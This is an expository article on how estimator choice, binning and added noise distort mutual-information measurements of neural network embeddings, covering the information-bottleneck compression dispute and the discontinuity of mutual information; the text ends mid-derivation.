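# How noise and estimator choice distort information-theoretic measurements of neural network embeddings

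## Mutual information, embeddings and the claims built on them

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his work on communication, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to the internal activity of neural networks. They use it to say what a network encodes, which layers keep or discard some feature of the input, and which words or images are responsible for an answer. But the vectors inside a modern network have hundreds or thousands of continuous dimensions. For such vectors, MI can be infinite or change sharply when the data change slightly, and different estimation methods can disagree.

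An embedding is the vector of activations a network uses to represent an input, a token (a word or part of a word) or a layer's state. Its width, the number of activations in the vector, can range from a few to thousands. In *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses simulated dark matter halos into three numbers. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) ran tests at the widths of two protein models, 4,096 and 5,120.

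A trained network usually produces the same embedding every time it receives the same input, so the randomness that MI requires comes from the choice of inputs. A researcher draws inputs from a dataset, and each draw yields a pair, such as the topic of a sentence and the sentence's embedding. The MI is a property of the distribution of those pairs, so it will generally differ between datasets even when the network is the same.

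### Entropy, mutual information and their variants

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a single variable: H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known, and MI is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

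The logarithm in the second form is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of one pair of values. It compares how often the two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. MI is the average PMI. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities.

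Suppose that half the sentences in a dataset are questions and half are statements, and that one activation in a network is high for 80% of the questions and 20% of the statements. Before looking at the activation, an observer has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the sentence type. Afterwards, one type has a probability of 80% and the other 20%, which leaves 0.500 nats. The MI is therefore 0.193 nats, or 28% of the original uncertainty. Averaging the PMI gives the same answer. A question with a high activation has probability 0.4, against 0.25 under independence, so its PMI is ln 1.6 = 0.470. A question with a low activation has a PMI of ln 0.4 = −0.916. For statements the two values are swapped, so the average over all sentences is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193.

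Conditional MI measures how much information one variable adds about another when a third is already known: I(X;Y|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|Y,W). If every question in the dataset ends with a question mark and no statement does, the activation adds nothing to what the punctuation already shows about whether a sentence is a question, so the conditional MI is zero. Conditioning can also create dependence. Two independent fair coin flips have zero MI, but once it is known whether they match, either flip determines the other and the conditional MI is 0.693 nats.

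The chain rule relates mutual information (MI) to conditional MI: I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁). The information a sequence of embeddings carries about an answer is therefore a sum of conditional terms, each counting only what the earlier embeddings did not supply. Adding up the separate MI of each embedding can count the same information many times. When there are two sources, the total also doesn't show where the information came from, as *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) points out for models that combine images with text. To find this out, several studies, including *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *GeoPID* (2026), use partial information decomposition (PID), which divides the total into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

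### Why interpretability researchers use it

Correlation detects only linear relationships. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Their correlation is zero even though X determines Y, and their mutual information is 0.637 nats. This matters for neural networks because they need not store features linearly.

MI is also attractive because one-to-one transformations leave it unchanged: I(X; g(Y)) = I(X;Y) whenever g has an inverse. A researcher can rotate, stretch or bend an embedding in this way without changing its true MI with the input. Two networks that hold the same content in different coordinates therefore get the same value. The drawback is that a fixed one-to-one scrambling of an embedding also preserves the MI, even if no later layer could use the result.

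Invariance follows from a more general theorem, the data processing inequality, which states that processing a variable cannot increase its information about another variable. If Z depends on Y only through X, then I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X). If the map from X to Z is invertible, the inequality also holds in the other direction, so the two sides are equal. In the example above, suppose a second unit copies the first unit's state but gets it wrong 10% of the time. The second unit's MI with the sentence type is 0.120 nats, compared with 0.193 nats for the first unit.

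Researchers can use the theorem to check their estimates. If each layer computes its state only from the full state of the previous layer, information about a label cannot increase with depth, so an estimate that rises contains error. This does not apply to the embedding of a single token, which can gain information from other tokens through a language model's attention mechanism. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) describes consistency tests based on the same principle, in which the tester corrupts the data in stages and checks that the estimate never rises.

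### The Gaussian case

For most distributions nobody can write the MI down in closed form. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ are the standard exception:

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

| ρ | I in nats | I in bits | Approximate error in I (nats) if ρ is off by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.208 | 0.0007 |
| 0.9 | 0.830 | 1.198 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 1.959 | 2.826 | 0.050 |

The last column comes from the slope of the formula, ρ/(1 − ρ²), which Foresti and colleagues use to explain why large MI is hard to measure even when the underlying statistic is simple. The slope grows roughly as e^(2I), so a small error in the correlation shifts the MI about 75 times as much at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0.5. The MI grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Foresti and colleagues also evaluate the formula at a correlation one part in a million below 1, close to the rounding limit of single-precision arithmetic,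 and get 6.56 nats, which is near the level at which estimates stopped rising in their own experiments.

### The quantity and its estimate

Everything so far concerns the true MI, I, which is a property of the full distribution. A researcher has only a finite sample and an estimator, a procedure that computes an approximate value, Î, from that sample. The estimator's bias is its average error over repeated samples, E[Î] − I. Its variance is the average squared distance of Î from its own mean, E[(Î − E[Î])²]. A large bias or a large variance can make a single estimate inaccurate, even if the other is small.

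MI estimates can be biased even in trivial cases. If two independent fair coins are tossed together twice, there is a one in four chance that both change between tosses. The sample then looks perfectly dependent, and the MI computed from the observed frequencies is 0.693 nats. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.173 nats, although the true MI is zero. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that, in general, sampling errors in the estimated probabilities do not cancel, because a value computed from those probabilities cannot fall below zero.

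Any estimator that averages PMI over the sample has a minimum variance that better design cannot remove. In the example of questions and statements, the PMI is either 0.470 or −0.916 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.55 nats, nearly three times the MI. Even if every PMI were known exactly, the average over 100 sentences would typically miss the MI by about 0.055 nats. Foresti and colleagues argue that this spread is a property of the distribution, and that researchers have been too quick to blame it on particular methods.

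Many estimators for embeddings add another source of variance. They train a critic, a neural network that distinguishes truly paired examples from re-paired ones, and compute the MI from its scores. Retraining the critic from a different random start gives a different answer on identical data. Even when estimates agree across retrainings, they can be inaccurate. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues planted a synthetic signal of known MI in vectors as wide as those of the two protein models, and three families of estimator gave stable values well below the true MI.

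A one-to-one map of either variable leaves the true MI unchanged, but it can change the estimate. Piras and colleagues tested this on Gaussian pairs with ρ = 0.6. They passed one variable through a cubic or a logarithmic map and ran their estimator 500 times at each of three sample sizes. With or without the map, the average error approached zero as the sample grew, and the spread of the estimates shrank as one over the square root of the sample size. But each test involved only one pair of scalar variables. Foresti and colleagues tested 64 independent pairs together, with a true MI of 128 nats. An estimator built on diffusion models recovered about 100 nats from Gaussian data, and about 50 after a one-to-one map had made each variable uniform.

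### The argument behind an attribution claim

An attribution claim is a statement that a given input, token, layer or modality is responsible for a model's output. Qian, Liu and colleagues made a typical one in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025). They gave competition mathematics problems to models trained to reason at length before answering, and scored the dependence between the embedding of each generated token and the embedding of the correct answer. The score stayed low at most steps and jumped at a few, on average no more than 5% of them. The tokens at the jumps were often "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", and they concluded that these tokens are crucial to the reasoning.

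To get from a number to a conclusion of this kind takes four premises, which authors seldom write out:

1. The quantity is well defined: for these variables the MI has a definite, finite value.
2. The estimate is close to that value.
3. The difference reported, between one token or layer and another, exceeds the error in the estimates.
4. Information that is present in the embedding is information that the model uses.

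If a continuous input can be reconstructed exactly from a continuous embedding, the mutual information between them is infinite. Software run on a finite sample will still usually return a finite, plausible number.

An estimate can be far from the true MI because of the sample, or because the researcher computed a different quantity. Qian and colleagues used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which measures dependence by comparing similarities among examples. It detects dependence reasonably well, but its value depends on the chosen similarity measure and, unlike MI, can change under one-to-one maps. A peak in it therefore need not be a peak in MI. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gives three conditions for expecting an estimate from a critic to be close to the true value: the data must have an underlying low-dimensional structure, the critic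 must be flexible enough to match it, and the sample must be large enough to resolve the dependence. The paper also notes that few researchers check reliability.

In the protein study, the measured difference did not exceed its error. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had earlier asked whether ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, loses information about interactions among three or four mutations faster than information about one or two. The first run gave a contrast of −0.107, which suggested that it does. A replication with identical code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and the contrast then ranged from −0.011 to +0.015 depending on how the evaluation re-paired the examples, so the biological finding did not hold up. A biased estimate can sometimes still support a comparison if the bias is much the same on both sides. In the planted-signal tests, the estimates were too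 low but ranked the signals correctly.

Measuring MI does not establish that a network uses the information in its embeddings, because MI describes a statistical relationship and involves no intervention on the network. Piras and colleagues write that through MI they aim to discover "what information is used by the model in making predictions", which assumes that the model uses the information MI detects. Qian and colleagues did intervene. When they prevented the models from generating the high-scoring tokens, accuracy fell substantially, whereas suppressing the same number of random tokens had little effect. This is evidence that the tokens matter, even if the MI estimates were poor, but it does not show that they matter because of the information in their embeddings.

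### Three things called noise

The literature uses "noise" for at least three things, and they act on different parts of this argument.

Sampling noise is the variation in an estimate that comes from having a finite number of examples. It does not change the true MI, and it shrinks with more data.

Nuisance dimensions are directions of an embedding that carry no information about the variable of interest. If they are independent of everything else, they do not change the true MI, but they can make it much harder to estimate, to a degree that depends on the estimator. Foresti and colleagues paired images that had only their class in common and compared image embeddings with 16 and 512 dimensions. The critic-based estimators were off by at most 0.03 nats at 16 dimensions and 0.05 nats at 512. The better of two diffusion-based estimators was off by 0.07 to 0.23 nats at 16 dimensions and returned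 no usable value at 512, since such methods have to model the whole embedding, including its irrelevant parts.

Measurement noise is noise or rounding that is not part of the network, and that a researcher adds to its activations only to make the MI finite or computable. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which treats language model training as a form of compression, rounds token embeddings into a discrete distribution before computing their information about the input. Unlike finite samples and irrelevant dimensions, this rounding changes the true MI. Added noise has the same effect. In simulated data from *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to the observations lowered the MI between them but did not change the inferred number of shared dimensions. More data cannot undo such a change, because the estimate converges on the MI of the noisy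 or rounded variables. The size of the change depends on how much noise the researcher adds.

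## Why the information between an input and its embedding can be infinite

Researchers add measurement noise because, without it, the MI between a network's input and its embedding is often infinite. Suppose a network receives a single number X, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one unit outputs Z = tanh(X). The tanh function always increases, so Z determines X exactly, including every decimal digit. The first digit is equally likely to take any of ten values, so knowing it removes ln 10 ≈ 2.303 nats of uncertainty. Each later digit is independent of the ones before it and adds the same amount. Z therefore carries at least k ln 10 nats about X for any number of digits k, so the MI is infinite.

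*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) derives the same result from the entropy formula. The entropy of a continuous variable falls without limit as its density narrows. Given the input X, the embedding Z is a single point, so H(Z|X) is minus infinity and the mutual information, H(Z) − H(Z|X), is infinite.

The MI can be infinite even when the embedding discards most of the input. For example, a layer that reduces an image to three numbers loses most of the image, but the MI is infinite if even one of those numbers varies continuously with the input.

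Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a general version for deterministic feed-forward networks. Their theorem has two conditions:

- At least part of the input's distribution must have a continuous density over some region, so the input cannot be confined to a list of separate values.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, must either have a continuous slope that is positive everywhere, or stretch and shrink distances only by limited factors.

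Tanh and the sigmoid, both S-shaped curves, have a positive slope everywhere. Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, meets the condition on distances. In networks that use these functions, the MI between the input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as setting every weight to zero, have probability zero when the weights are random.

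The theorem does not cover ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative value. If the inputs fall into two separate clusters, a few ReLU units can produce an output that is constant within each cluster. That output has only two values, so its MI with the input is at most ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. But if the output varies smoothly over even a small continuous region of the inputs, the MI is infinite again.

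### Finite datasets

A researcher usually has n examples rather than a continuous distribution. If we treat those examples as the whole distribution, each with probability 1/n, the input has an entropy of ln n. With almost any weights, a network that meets the condition on activations maps n different inputs to n different embeddings. Each embedding then identifies its example, so I(X;Z) = ln n.

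If 4,096 equally likely examples all have different embeddings, the mutual information (MI) between example and embedding is 8.318 nats. It is the same for every layer, before and after training, and however accurate the network is. The value can change only when two examples start or stop sharing exactly the same embedding. Text has the same problem even without a fixed dataset, because a passage of limited length is one of finitely many token sequences. If different passages always have different embeddings, the MI between passage and embedding equals the entropy of the text.

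The true value of I(X;Z) in such a network is either infinite or constant, so *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2019) concludes that any change in I(X;Z) measured during training must come from the measurement.

### Bins and added noise

Binning makes the MI finite by dividing the range of each unit into intervals and replacing each activation with the label of its interval. The embedding becomes a list of labels with a finite number of possible values. In a deterministic network the input fixes the labels, so H(bin(Z)|X) is zero and the MI is the entropy of the labels:

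I(X; bin(Z)) = H(bin(Z))

Adding independent noise ε to the embedding has a similar effect. The MI becomes I(X; Z+ε) = H(Z+ε) − H(ε), which depends on how far apart the embeddings of different inputs are compared with the width of the noise. Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that the standard deviation of the noise therefore plays much the same role as the bin width.

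A single neuron shows how much the bin width matters. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a tanh unit to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. The unit learned a bias of about −2.3 times its weight w, so its output is roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)). As w grows during training, the outputs first move apart and then pile up near −1 and 1. If the four inputs are equally likely, the binned MI in nats is:

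| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | True MI | Bins of width 0.5 | Bins of width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.053, −0.033, −0.013, 0.007 | 1.386 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.1 | −0.485, −0.319, −0.129, 0.070 | 1.386 | 0.562 | 1.386 |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 1.386 | 0.562 | 1.040 |
| 2 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.989, 0.885 | 1.386 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

The true MI is ln 4 in every row because the four outputs always differ, even if only in the sixth decimal place. With bins of width 0.5, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 always share a bin, so the measured MI never changes. With bins of width 0.1, the measured MI rises to its maximum and then falls by 0.824 nats, which looks like the neuron gaining and then losing information about the inputs. Both columns are correct values of H(bin(Z)) for the same neuron, measured at different resolutions.

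Goldfeld and colleagues used Gaussian noise instead of bins and got the same pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the MI rose and then dropped twice, as the outputs for the three inputs in one class merged. With much larger noise, those three outputs were indistinguishable from the start, and the MI only rose.

Rescaling the activations can also change the binned MI by a large amount, even though the true MI stays the same. Multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as making the bins ten times narrower.

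Work on autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few features and then reconstruct it, shows that the noise level can determine the measured dependence. *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis* (Hu and Príncipe, 2026) uses a measure related to MI that averages the ratio of joint to independent probability without taking its logarithm. It equals 1 when the variables are independent. Without added noise, the estimated dependence between input and features kept growing during training. In one comparison it reached 1,508, where the estimator's design capped it at 2,000. A critic-based estimator of ordinary MI returned a plausible 4.68 for the same noise-free pair.

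Hu and Príncipe then added Gaussian noise to a single feature. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the dependence was 28.78 for a toy dataset of points in two crescents and 28.87 for images of handwritten digits. With a variance of 0.01, it was 3.77 for both. They suggest that the value depends mainly on the noise and the number of features, and little on the dataset. A direct calculation supports this. For a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, with noise of variance 0.0001 added, the same measure is about 29.

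### The dispute over compression during training

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers disagreed about whether networks compress their inputs as they learn, and much of the disagreement came from different choices of bins and noise. The information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015, holds that a good embedding Z keeps the input X's information about the label Y and discards as much of the rest as possible. I(Y;Z) should therefore rise during training, and I(X;Z) should eventually fall.

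Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported this pattern in 2017. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units, to sort 4,096 strings of 12 binary digits into two classes. By Geiger's account, they divided each unit's range into 30 bins and found that I(Y;Z) rose quickly before I(X;Z) began a long decline. They attributed the decline to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples, and linked the decline to generalization, the ability to perform well on new examples. But with 4,096 distinct inputs and tanh units, the true I(X;Z) was 8.318 nats throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened towards that value.

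Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the finding in 2018. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the decline disappeared. They argued that the decline came from saturation, in which more and more tanh outputs gather near −1 and 1 during training, where they share bins. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and tend to spread out. As Geiger recounts, Saxe and colleagues also saw compression when they trained on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness of small batches. They found compression in a tanh network that had badly overfitted its training data, but not in a linear network that generalized well.

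Chelombiev and colleagues responded that a fixed bin width was unsuitable for ReLU networks. The largest activation could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training, so bins wide enough for one layer could put nearly all of another layer's activations in the lowest bin. They set the bin edges separately for each layer and stage, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. In a second method, they scaled the added noise to the layer's largest activation.

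For each activation function, 50 networks were trained from different random starts. Measured with adaptive bins, some ReLU networks showed compression and others did not, and the average was nearly flat. Networks using several other activation functions without an upper limit did show compression on average, as did ReLU networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Only compression in the final layer was correlated with generalization. Geiger finds the results with adaptive bins particularly hard to interpret because the bins change with the activations they measure.

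Goldfeld and colleagues changed the network itself by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and use, so that later layers received the noisy values. This makes the mutual information finite, and the noise that limits it also limits the information later layers can use. To check that such networks resemble ordinary ones, they trained image classifiers on handwritten digits. The ordinary version made an average of 50 errors on the validation images, and versions with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 0.1 made 50 and 51. At 0.5, the number rose to 2,200.

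In the network with five tanh layers, now with noise of standard deviation 0.005, the MI between the input and the fifth hidden layer rose at first. It then fell from about the 80th pass through the training data, when the embeddings of inputs from the same class began to cluster. So compression does occur in some networks whose MI is well defined. But it did not coincide with better generalization. Error on held-out data increased late in training while two layers were still compressing. When a constraint on the weights kept the units from saturating, the compression vanished and the held-out error did not increase.

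In these noisy networks, the binned entropy rose and fell with the MI, although the values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies of deterministic networks had measured clustering, in which the embeddings of many inputs move close together and so occupy fewer bins. Clustering is a real change in the network and may well be worth measuring, but it loses no information, because tiny differences between the embeddings still identify each input.

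Binning can also miss clustering when the embedding is wide. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit in their ordinary digit classifier just two bins. Even so, the binned entropy of every layer stayed close to ln 10,000 = 9.210 nats, the maximum for 10,000 images, because almost every image produced a different combination of bins. The binned entropy of most individual units in the third layer did decline gradually. With two bins each, 4,096 units allow 2^4096 combinations, so ordinary binning is of little use at the widths of current language models.

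Binary networks are a cleaner test because their activations take only two values and need no binning. In one study Geiger describes, each unit switched on or off at random with a probability set by its inputs, so the researchers could compute the MI exactly. On the same 4,096 strings, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) both rose throughout training. I(X;Z) did not fall even when the training objective rewarded a low value. In another study, of deterministic binary networks, I(X;Z) fell while I(Y;Z) rose, with no separate compression phase. After reviewing the literature, Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one.

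### Language model training as compression

*Learning is Forgetting* applies the information bottleneck theory to large language models. It tracks the pre-training of OLMo2, a family of open models, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimated information about the text that follows a token rose first, and the estimated information about the input then fell at about the time the model's prediction error began to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no sustained compression. Across 47 models from several families, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52).

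The study uses a "soft" form of binning:

1. It scales each token embedding to unit length, so that only its direction matters.
2. It compares the embedding with 100 random points on a sphere and divides it among them, giving larger shares to nearer points. A temperature setting controls how sharply the shares fall off with distance.
3. It averages the shares over all tokens and computes the entropy of the result.
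4. It repeats this for each token type separately, and subtracts the weighted average of those entropies from the overall entropy.

The study divides the result by ln 100 and averages it over layers, so the final scale runs from 0 to 1.

The true MI is finite here because the "input" is the identity of the current token, or of a run of up to four tokens. These labels are discrete, so their true MI with the embedding cannot exceed their entropy. The true MI may still be constant during training. If two different tokens never produce exactly the same embedding, the embedding always identifies the token, and the true MI equals the token's entropy throughout training. A measured decline would then reflect the limited resolution of the soft bins, much as it did in the tanh networks.

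The temperature largely sets that resolution. At a very high temperature, every embedding is spread almost evenly over the 100 points, and the measured MI is close to zero. At a very low temperature, each embedding belongs almost entirely to its nearest point, as in ordinary binning. *Learning is Forgetting* sets the temperature to approximately 1/√(2d ln 100) for embeddings of width d, so that models of different widths can be compared. At a width of 5,120, this is about 0.0046.

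The paper tested some of these choices, and the rise and fall also appeared with 50 points instead of 100, with two other datasets, and when every token type counted equally, however common it was. It reports no test with other temperatures or another kind of estimator. The 50-point test is weak evidence about the effect of temperature, because the formula would raise the temperature by only about 8%. Bin width mattered a great deal in the earlier dispute, so until someone varies the temperature widely, the two phases are best regarded as a finding about this estimator at this resolution.

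*Learning is Forgetting* offers its entropy estimates as a way to compare models on the same data, and does not claim that they recover the true entropy of the embeddings. The correlation with benchmark scores can hold even if the estimates measure clustering rather than information, because clustering could predict performance just as well. The claim that models approach "optimal" compression also relies on the bound I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z), which follows from the data processing inequality if the embedding depends on the following text only through X. When X is just the current token, this bound can fail, because the embedding also draws on earlier tokens that help predict what comes next. Some of the estimates for runs of four tokens violated the bound, which the paper attributes to sparse data.

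### Discrete labels

Some MI measurements on a deterministic network can still be meaningful. If Y is a label with a finite number of values, such as the topic of a sentence or the class of an image, then I(Y;Z) cannot exceed H(Y). For ten equally common classes, the limit is 2.303 nats, however wide or precise the embedding is. Amjad and Geiger point out that, for continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite under the conditions of their theorem, but I(Y;Z) is finite and can in principle be computed. The MI between two embeddings of the same continuous input can also be infinite, because both may vary with the same underlying quantity.

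Even a finite I(Y;Z) can be uninformative about the network. If a researcher treats the n examples in a dataset as the whole distribution, and all have different embeddings, then I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) at every layer, even if no later layer could extract the label. To learn about the wider distribution, the researcher has to estimate I(Y;Z) from the sample. This again requires a bin width or its equivalent, but the estimate now has a definite value to approximate. The bins must be narrow enough to separate the classes, and the sample must be large enough to fill them, because a binned estimate from too few examples is biased.

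Fano's inequality can also reveal some bad estimates, because it gives the minimum MI that a classifier must have with the label to reach a given accuracy. Geiger cites a digit classifier with a reported accuracy of 96.93%, for which the estimated I(Y;Z) at the last layer was about 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. For ten equally common digits, that accuracy requires at least 2.1 nats. The estimate was therefore less than a third of the true value, and Geiger suggests that the added noise may have been too large.

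## How small perturbations change mutual information

Measuring an embedding against a discrete label keeps the MI finite but not stable. A change of one millionth in a single activation can take the true MI from zero to its maximum. Adding noise removes the jump, but the MI then depends on the size of the noise relative to the activations.

### One tiny coordinate

Suppose an embedding has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, and 767 of them are unrelated to whether a sentence is a question or a statement. The last coordinate is +e for questions and −e for statements, and half the sentences are questions. Whether e is 1 or 0.000001, this coordinate identifies the sentence type, so the mutual information (MI) between the embedding and the sentence type is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If e is 0, the coordinate is the same for every sentence and the MI is zero.

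The jump follows from the invariance that makes MI attractive. Multiplying a coordinate by any nonzero number is a one-to-one map, so it leaves the MI unchanged. The MI is therefore the same for every positive e instead of declining gradually as e shrinks. Any measure of dependence that is unaffected by rescaling has the same problem.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the coordinate. The MI then depends only on the ratio e/s:

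| e/s | MI with the label (nats) | Accuracy of the best guess from this coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.689 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.633 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0.337 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 69.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 54.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

The I-MMSE theorem, stated in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), explains the two ends of the table. According to the theorem, the MI grows with the signal-to-noise ratio at a rate equal to half the minimum mean squared error. Here the signal-to-noise ratio is e²/s², and the error is the mean squared error of the best reconstruction of the label, coded as +1 or −1, from the noisy coordinate. When the noise is much larger than the signal, the best reconstruction is close to zero for every sentence. Its squared error is then about 1, so the MI is about half of e²/s², which gives 0.005 nats at e/s = 0.1. When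 the signal is strong, the error is close to zero and the MI levels off just below ln 2.

Many coordinates can together carry substantial information about a label even if each has an e/s of only 0.1. Suppose all 768 coordinates carried the same label at that strength, each with independent noise. Their average would have a signal 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8 times its noise, and the MI would be 0.685 nats, almost the maximum. Whether added noise hides the information in weak coordinates therefore depends on how many there are.

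### Why mutual information jumps in only one direction

A small enough perturbation of a distribution can add a lot of MI, but it can't remove much. The mathematical name for this property is lower semicontinuity. If pairs (Xₙ, Yₙ) converge in distribution to (X, Y), then

I(X;Y) ≤ lim inf I(Xₙ;Yₙ)

The MI at the limit can be lower than the values leading up to it, but never higher. In the example, the MI stays at 0.693 nats as e approaches 0, but is zero at e = 0. When e is positive, noise much smaller than e removes almost no MI. How small the noise must be depends on e, so no single noise level is safe for every embedding.

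The property comes from a formula for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. MI is the divergence of the joint distribution from the one the variables would have if they were independent. *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against Pᶜ* (2026) uses the formula in a short proof. For MI, it works as follows:

1. Choose a continuous function g, with bounded values, that gives every pair a score.
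2. Take the average score of true pairs.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the average of e^g over pairs drawn independently (here e is the base of natural logarithms).

The result never exceeds the MI, and good choices of g bring it as close as we like. For any fixed g, the result changes continuously with the distribution. The MI is the least upper bound of these continuous quantities, so when a sequence of distributions converges, the MI can drop suddenly at the limit but can't jump up.

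In the tiny-coordinate example, let g be +3 when the coordinate has the right sign for the label and −3 when it has the wrong sign, provided its size is at least 0.01. For smaller sizes, g varies linearly between these values. This function gives 0.691 nats at e = 0.01, almost the full MI, but only 0.030 at e = 0.0001. A narrower function that reaches ±3 at 0.0001 gives 0.691 again. Each such function eventually fails as e shrinks, but for any e above zero, a narrower one still gives almost the full MI.

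*Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (2015) proves that MI is not continuous, even for two variables confined to the range from 0 to 1. The paper shows that the squared Linfoot correlation, which converts MI into a number between 0 and 1, is also discontinuous. It contrasts both with a smoothed version of MI that is continuous.

A perturbation can also be small because it affects few examples. If X and Y are independent and each uniform over k values, making Y an exact copy of X in 1% of pairs raises the MI from zero to 0.0004 nats when k is 10, 0.016 when k is 1,000, and 0.082 when k is a million. For continuous variables, the MI becomes infinite. *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014) makes the general point that the MI on a grid of fixed size is continuous, but moving a little probability can change it more when the grid is finer.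 Binning therefore removes the discontinuity, but the sensitivity gradually returns as the bins get finer.

Noise can have a similar effect to a fixed grid. With s fixed above zero, the MI in the tiny-coordinate example falls smoothly to zero as e shrinks. *Capacity Analysis for Continuous Alphabet Channels with Side Information, Part I* gives general conditions under which the MI between a noisy channel's input and output is continuous in the input distribution.

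### Noise in hundreds of coordinates

Noise can change the mutual information (MI) between an embedding and a label by at most the label's entropy, because the MI can't exceed that entropy. The MI between a noisy embedding and the original continuous embedding has no such limit.

Take one activation X, with a Gaussian distribution of variance σ², and add independent Gaussian noise N of variance s². The differential entropy of a Gaussian with variance v is ½ ln(2πev). The noisy activation X + N has variance σ² + s², and once X is known, only the noise remains uncertain. So

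I(X; X+N) = ½ ln(2πe(σ² + s²)) − ½ ln(2πes²) = ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²)

This is the earlier formula for correlated Gaussians in another form, because the squared correlation between X and X + N is σ²/(σ² + s²).

If the d coordinates of an embedding are independent, and so is the noise in each, the total MI is the sum of d such terms:

I = Σᵢ ½ ln(1 + σᵢ²/s²)

Halving s quadruples each signal-to-noise ratio. When the ratio is already high, this adds about ½ ln 4 = ln 2 nats of mutual information per coordinate, or d ln 2 nats across d coordinates. For 768 coordinates, that is about 530 nats. The table assumes that every activation has a standard deviation of 1.

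| Standard deviation of noise | MI per coordinate (nats) | MI over 768 coordinates (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 266 |
| 0.1 | 2.308 | 1,772 |
| 0.05 | 2.997 | 2,302 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 3,537 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 5,305 |

Nothing about the network differs between the rows. At low noise, the total depends mainly on s and on the number of coordinates.

Activations in a real network are neither independent nor exactly Gaussian. If they are Gaussian but correlated, the formula still works when its variances are those of the principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which the embedding varies. If only 50 of the 768 components vary by much more than the noise, and the rest by much less, halving s adds about 50 ln 2, or 35 nats. For activations that are not Gaussian, the formula gives an upper limit, since a Gaussian has the highest MI of any distribution with the same variances.

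### Which distributions lose most

Noise weakens strong dependence more than weak dependence, and de Bruijn's identity quantifies the difference. In the identity's original form, adding Gaussian noise of variance t to a variable raises its entropy at a rate of half its Fisher information. *Mutual Information Estimation via Score-to-Fisher Bridge for Nonlinear Gaussian Noise Channels* (2025) describes Fisher information as a measure of how sharp a distribution is, and noise smooths sharp distributions quickly.

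Foresti and colleagues apply the identity to MI. They add independent noise of variance t to both variables, and the MI then changes at the rate

dI/dt = −½ E[ ‖∇PMI‖² ]

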